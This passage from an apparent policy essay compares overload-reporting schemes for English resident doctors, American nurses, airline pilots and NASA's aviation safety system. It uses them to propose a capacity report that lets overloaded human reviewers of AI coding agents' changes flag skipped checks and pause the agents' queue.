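Companies have reasons to keep such reports internal. On the web page that introduces its policy, OpenAI distinguishes raising concerns from revealing trade secrets. Confidentiality agreements still forbid the latter, except in disclosures that the law protects, and OpenAI cites the technology's importance for US national security as a reason. Transformer notes that executives also fear staff could leak whatever they liked and call it whistleblowing. The Information reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies have lobbied against laws with whistleblower protections, arguing that these could expose trade secrets.

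The argument about secrets is weak for this particular report. Nobody could learn how to build a model from the number of changes and reviewers, and Anthropic has published similar figures about itself. A report that names the unread files could help an attacker, but the Institute for Law & AI reasonably proposes a government office to receive such reports securely. The argument also doesn't explain why a company would withhold its reporting policy, since, as AIWI points out, a reporting procedure contains no secrets.

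OpenAI gives a better reason in its policy, which is that judging a safety concern often takes a lot of context. An official who hears that reviewers have two minutes per change can't tell whether this is reckless or whether automated tests already catch nearly everything that matters. The people who can slow the agents also work for the company, so a reviewer whose managers don't know about the overload will usually get help fastest by reporting it internally.

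AIWI is more suspicious of internal channels. It recommends getting legal advice before escalating a high-stakes concern, and cites research in which internal whistleblowers accounted for over 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. But AIWI also cites evidence that most people try internal channels first, so the figure doesn't show that reporting internally is riskier. If nine in ten reporters try internal channels first, they will make up about nine in ten retaliation cases even if the risk is the same for every channel.

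AIWI has a stronger point about the law. The Dodd-Frank Act, a US financial law, doesn't protect people from retaliation if they report only inside their company, whereas SB 53 protects covered employees who tell a manager. Getting legal advice makes sense before alleging a violation, but it would be a heavy burden for a reviewer who wants to say that the queue is too long. A reviewer who thinks a lawyer is necessary may decide that the queue isn't worth mentioning.

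The argument for reporting only inside the company fails when managers already know about the problem and have chosen to do nothing. More context won't change their minds, and customers still rely on the work because they believe a person checks it. The reviewer then needs an outside authority that accepts a report of danger without proof of a violation, but a contractor in California may not have one that also protects their job.

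## What do schemes for reporting overload in hospitals and aviation show?

Some workers can already report that they have too much to do without alleging that anyone broke a rule. Resident doctors in England, who are qualified but still in training, have had a scheme for this since 2016, called exception reporting. When doctors finish a shift late or miss a break, they file a short form to record that the day departed from the agreed schedule. American nurses and airline pilots have their own schemes, with different strengths.

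### How a doctor reports an overrun

The rules are part of the doctors' employment contract. The current version, NHS Employers' *Doctors dentists in training 2016 TCS version 14 June 2026* (2026), gives a doctor 28 days to report an overrun. The compulsory fields cover little more than the doctor's identity, the shift, the type of problem, the extra hours and a choice between payment and time off. Explaining what happened is optional. Doctors can report late finishes, missed breaks, poor clinical support or the wrong mix of skills on a shift.

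For overruns of up to two hours, the employer may check only whether the doctor worked the time, and may not argue that a better-organised doctor would have finished sooner. Human resources staff compare the report with the rota and with proof of time and place. The BMA, the doctors' union, says in *Exception reporting in England* (2026) that this proof may be a screenshot from a maps app. Since August 2026 the employer has had seven days to deal with a report. If it misses the deadline, an official called the guardian of safe working hours can settle the matter.

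A doctor who sees an immediate danger tells the responsible senior clinician in person. If that clinician agrees, the doctor gets time off at once, extra support, or both. The guardian must hear about it within 24 hours and review the work schedule.

### The guardian and the fines

Every hospital employer has to appoint a guardian, who can't hold any other management role there. Two doctors in training sit on the appointment panel. The guardian sees every exception report, can order a review of a schedule that doctors regularly overrun, and reports to the hospital's board at least once a quarter. The public can read these board reports online. If a director doesn't resolve a serious problem that the guardian has raised, the problem goes to the next board meeting.

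The guardian also fines departments, for example when a shift exceeds 13 hours or a doctor averages more than 48 hours a week. The doctor receives extra pay for those hours, and the fine goes into a fund for doctors' training and working conditions.

The guardian's independence is limited because the employer makes the appointment, decides how much time the job gets and has an executive contribute to the guardian's appraisal. A hospital can also neglect the arrangements the scheme needs. Gale (2026), writing as guardian at a hospital in Chester, reports in *Annual Report on Safe Working Hours* that the hospital had no working account for collecting fines. The problem came up in October 2024, and the hospital opened an account in December 2025.

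The same hospital does seem to have acted on what doctors reported. Its gastroenterology department, which had two unfilled posts, produced 39 of the 222 reports in 2025. The department asked for temporary cover, often without success, and arranged for more senior doctors to return to the ward at 4 p.m. so that everyone could leave on time. General surgery got money for an extra daytime doctor for a year. Doctors had also complained in meetings, and in acute medicine in an open letter, so the exception reports may not be the only reason for these changes. Elsewhere, according to the GMC's *Exception reporting two years on*, the reports often led hospitals to correct rota errors quickly.

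### Why most overruns went unreported

The first national count, by the health-service magazine HSJ, found about 60,000 reported breaches in roughly two years, or about two per doctor, which is only a small fraction of the overruns. *Quantitative and qualitative analysis of exception reporting at a district general hospital* (Underwood, Yunus and Gibson, 2021) examined a year of reports at a hospital with 240 trainees and found 204, fewer than one each. It also cites an analysis elsewhere in which trainees reported only 1.2% of the occasions on which they worked beyond their hours. If that rate held at this hospital, the 182 reports of late finishes or early starts would represent about 15,000 occasions, or 63 per trainee, a little more than one a week. The estimate is rough, but one late finish a week is plausible for a doctor on a hospital ward.

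Doctors stood to gain money by reporting but mostly didn't report. Until 2026, the supervisor who approved a doctor's report could also judge that doctor's progress. In one survey that Underwood and colleagues cite, 61% of trainees worried that reporting would reflect badly on their competence, and in another, 29% had been told not to report. One trainee said a more senior doctor had blamed an overrun entirely on poor time management. In *Evaluating the well-being of ENT trainees in the UK*, 23% of the ear, nose and throat trainees surveyed wouldn't feel confident reporting problems with their working conditions to anyone, mostly because they feared repercussions or seeming difficult or unable to cope.

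Doubt that reporting leads to action also kept some doctors from reporting. *Developing the ‘gripes’ tool for junior doctors to report concerns* lists it among the most common reasons junior doctors give for not raising concerns. At the hospital Underwood and colleagues studied, 13% of reports never got an answer. Supervisors closed half of the others within 16 days, but the slowest took 341 days. They formally rejected only two of the 204 reports, so a report was far more likely to go unanswered than to be formally rejected.

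Reporting also takes time, which overloaded people lack. In *Nationwide survey on Japanese residents’ experience with and barriers to incident reporting*, 45% of respondents named the time it takes as a barrier, while only 6% feared punishment. The survey was about safety incidents, which usually need more explanation than a shift that ran late.

Experienced doctors reported least. First-year doctors filed 70% of the reports in the study by Underwood and colleagues, and at Chester the most senior trainees filed one of the 222 reports. Senior trainees may cope better, or they may have more to lose by admitting that they can't cope. A company that heard about overload only from its newest code reviewers couldn't tell which explanation applied, and might wrongly conclude that the new reviewers just needed practice.

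Low numbers of reports can reassure even the person appointed to look for problems. Arthur, in *GoSW Lead Employer Report*, notes that figures for the last quarter of 2024 "remain low" and treats the reports received as assurance about safe hours. That inference works only if doctors report most of their overruns.

### What changed in 2026

Employers and the doctors' union accepted in NHS Employers' *Framework agreement exception reporting* (2025) that the old practice led to under-reporting. Their reform took effect on 4 February 2026, after two postponements. Supervisors no longer approve extra hours, and reports are confidential. An employer that reveals a doctor's report to the wrong person pays £500. An employer that leaves a doctor unable to use the system for more than a week after a complaint pays £500 per doctor per week, up from £250 until August. NHS England (2026) told hospitals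 that weren't ready by February to start fining themselves.

It is too early to say whether doctors now report more. NHS England surveyed the doctors who represent their colleagues at each hospital for its *10 Point Plan to improve resident doctors’ working lives* (2026). Of the 103 who replied, 44 named exception reporting among the changes that had helped most, and eight listed it among the areas most in need of improvement. But most of those invited didn't reply, and those who did were partly judging a programme they help to run. Gale had seen no large increase in reports at Chester by March, which seemed different from the rest of the country. Hospitals have had to submit standard quarterly figures since July, according to NHS England's *Exception Reporting data collection* (2026). The formal evaluation starts in February 2028.

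Even a perfect version of this scheme would miss much of what happens in code review, because it relies on doctors reporting the extra hours they work when they stay late to finish. A reviewer who keeps up by spending two minutes on each change instead of 18 goes home on time and would have no extra hours to report. A scheme for reviewers therefore has to record the checks they skipped.

### Nurses who accept an assignment under protest

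Unionised nurses in many American hospitals can record an overload at the start of a shift, before anything has gone wrong, on a form usually called an "assignment despite objection". A nurse first tells the supervisor that the assignment is unsafe. If nothing changes, the nurse normally takes it anyway, since refusing may lead to discipline or an accusation of abandoning patients. The nurse then records on the form the unit, the number of patients and staff, the reason for the objection, and the supervisor's response. One copy goes to the supervisor and another to the union.

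The form is evidence that the nurse gave a warning, which may help before a licensing board or a court. It doesn't transfer liability to the hospital, though nurses sometimes believe it does. The nurse still owes the patient proper care, and the patient can still sue.

Texas's safe harbor law goes further. A nurse who invokes it in good faith when given an assignment can do the work while a committee of peers reviews the objection, normally within 14 days. Meanwhile, the employer may not retaliate and the nurse's licence is protected. Even this law does not change civil liability.

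Nobody appears to publish a national count of objection forms or to have tested whether the forms improve staffing. Unions take them to staffing committees and contract negotiations, where many forms about the same ward are harder to dismiss than one person's complaint. The clearest results come where a contract also sets staffing levels. In 2023 an arbitrator ordered Mount Sinai Hospital in New York to pay neonatal intensive-care nurses about $127,000 for shifts that fell below the levels in their union contract. Forms can help prove such a shortfall, but the arbitrator could enforce a staffing level only because the contract set one.

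### Pilots who are too tired to fly

Under US rules in force since 2014, passenger airline pilots must declare before each flight that they are fit for duty. If a pilot reports being too tired, the airline may not let that pilot continue and must find another or delay the flight. Cargo airlines are exempt from these rules.

Pilots don't always use this power. In 2012 the European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots' unions, reported on surveys of more than 6,000 European pilots and estimated that 70% to 80% of tired pilots would not file a fatigue report or declare themselves unfit. The association was campaigning for stricter limits on flying hours, but the pattern is much like the one among English doctors. A pilot who calls in tired strands passengers and colleagues and, at some airlines, may lose pay.

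Pilots can also report to an organisation that is neither their employer nor their regulator. In December 1974 an airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board, after its crew misunderstood when they could safely descend. Six weeks earlier another airline's crew had made the same mistake and narrowly survived. That airline warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach other airlines. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) then invited pilots to report such errors, but they were reluctant to admit them to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA, which has no power over pilots, began to receive the reports instead.

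NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System now receives roughly 100,000 reports a year from pilots, controllers, cabin crew and mechanics, and has received more than two million in total. Analysts may phone the reporter. They then remove the names and return the identifying part of the form to the reporter, who keeps it as proof of having reported. NASA warns the FAA and others about urgent hazards and publishes anonymous accounts.

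The FAA waives the penalty for an unintended breach of its rules if the pilot reported it within ten days and has no finding of a violation in the past five years, though the breach still goes on the pilot's record. The waiver does not cover crimes or accidents. NASA cannot make anyone fix a hazard. Because reporting is voluntary, the number of reports doesn't measure how often something happens.

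CIRAS, a similar British service mainly for railway staff, also accepts complaints about how employers organise work. Its *Reports closed* (2026) lists one about fatigue among crews working from Manchester Piccadilly station and another about the design of a new roster at Doncaster, without identifying a culprit in either title.

### The schemes compared

| | Exception reports | Nurses' objection forms | Pilots' fatigue calls (US) | NASA's system |
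|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives the report? | Human resources and the guardian | Supervisor and union | The airline | NASA |
| Is the reporter protected? | Yes, by contract, with fines for leaks | Partly; more in Texas | Depends on the airline's policy | From FAA penalties, with exceptions |
| Is filing quick? | Yes | Fairly | Yes | Less so, because it needs a written account |
| Must someone respond? | Yes, within seven days | Only where a contract or state law says so | Yes, at once | No |
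| Can work stop? | If a senior doctor agrees | Usually not | Yes, for that pilot | No |

NASA is the most independent recipient of reports, but it has the least power to change anything. The pilot's call has the most immediate effect, but the pilot has to openly disrupt everyone's day to make it. English doctors have the strongest guarantee of an answer, but they got much of that guarantee only after a decade in which most overruns went unrecorded.

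Giving code reviewers a pilot's right to stop work would do little for them. If one of ten reviewers stopped, the other nine would each have 178 changes to review instead of 160. Reviewers need the right to stop the agents' queue.

NASA's form of immunity also needs changing for AI oversight. It covers only unintended breaches, but reviewers who approve changes without opening the tests usually know they are doing so, which would exclude most rubber-stamping. The ten-day limit is also too short, because overload builds up over weeks.

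### A capacity report for AI reviewers

The following design is untested for AI oversight. Its short form and deadline come from the doctors' scheme, its independent recipient comes partly from NASA's, and its power to put work on hold comes from the pilots'.

| Part of the form | Example |
|---|---|
| Volume | 1,600 changes today for ten reviewers |
| Time per item | 2.25 minutes available; the team's standard is 6 |
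| Checks skipped | Test files unopened for most changes; nobody runs the code |
| What reviewers can no longer judge | Whether different agents' changes to the login system work together |
| Reply due | Noon on the second working day, from the director in charge of the agents |

Software fills in the first two lines and the last. The reviewer ticks the skipped checks and writes a sentence about what nobody can judge, which should take about two minutes. A form that took ten minutes would use up the time for more than four reviews, so busy people would be unlikely to send it.

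The report goes to a guardian outside the engineering department. Reviewers help choose the guardian, whom the director can't dismiss. Contractors send their reports to the same guardian instead of to their own employer. The company promises not to discipline anyone for skipped checks they disclose, including earlier ones. The promise doesn't cover a reviewer who knowingly approved a fault or invented test results.

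### One report from Monday to Wednesday

On Monday afternoon, one of the ten reviewers sends the report in the example. The guardian checks the volume against the log and asks each of the ten separately which checks they are skipping. Seven give much the same answer. The guardian can now send the director a report from the team, and the director cannot tell who started it.

The director may slow the agents, add reviewers, decide in writing which changes will be accepted unread, or dispute the figures with evidence. A promise to look into the problem doesn't count as a reply. If the director does none of these by noon on Wednesday, a program limits the queue to 600 changes a day, which gives reviewers six minutes for each change.

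On Wednesday morning the director limits the agents to 1,000 changes a day. Reviewers will spend 12 minutes on each of the 200 riskiest changes and six minutes each on another 200, which uses all of their 3,600 minutes. The other 600 will go in after automated tests only and will be logged as not read by a person. More time wouldn't help with the login changes, because reviewers can't tell how those changes interact. The director holds them until the agents submit them one at a time and an engineer who knows the system can test each one.

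The guardian tells the reviewers what the director decided and why. Two weeks later, the guardian plants known faults among the 400 reviewed changes to see whether reviewers now catch more of them. If they don't, the team had a problem besides lack of time.

### Objections

Managers might fear a flood of reports. NHS Employers' *Exception reporting reform FAQs* (2026) tell hospitals to expect more reports after the reform and no extra money to handle them. A software company can reduce the work by keeping one open report per queue and adding later reports to it, so that fifty complaints about the same backlog need one answer. If most queues still have open reports, either the company is badly overloaded or its standard for a proper review is too high, and the director should change the workload or the standard. The guardian also needs enough time for the job.

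Some reviewers might exaggerate their overload to get an easier week or to delay a rival team's release. The experience of English doctors suggests that under-reporting is the greater danger, because they under-reported heavily even though a report could earn them money. Reviewers' claims can be checked against the log, which records the volume of work, and planted faults can test whether they are missing more. NHS Employers relies on similar checks for doctors, including a signed declaration and an inspection of the data attached to their evidence. However, skipped checks are harder to verify than hours worked, and a whole team could agree to give the same false account.

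The company's lawyers may have the most serious complaint, which is that a customer who later suffers from a fault can ask a court for the reviewer's written statement that nobody opens the test files. The company could reply that its log already shows 1,600 approvals by ten people, and that a prompt decision in response to the report is good evidence of care. This reply fails if the director ignores the report, which is partly why there is a deadline. It also does little for the reviewer, because an employer that promises not to punish someone still can't stop a third party from suing. A legislature could offer more protection. US law already keeps some hospital safety reports out of most lawsuits, though similar secrecy for AI companies might also hide problems from the customers who rely on the checks.

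A company that slows its agents may also lose customers to a competitor that doesn't. Hospitals in England all work under the same national contract, and passenger airlines in the US all follow the same fatigue rules, so none gains much by going without a scheme. An AI company that adopted capacity reports on its own couldn't count on its competitors to do the same. It could still answer the reports without slowing its agents, since the director may let changes in unread as long as the decision is in writing. Under enough pressure, a director might choose that every time, and customers would be no safer unless the company also told them about these decisions.
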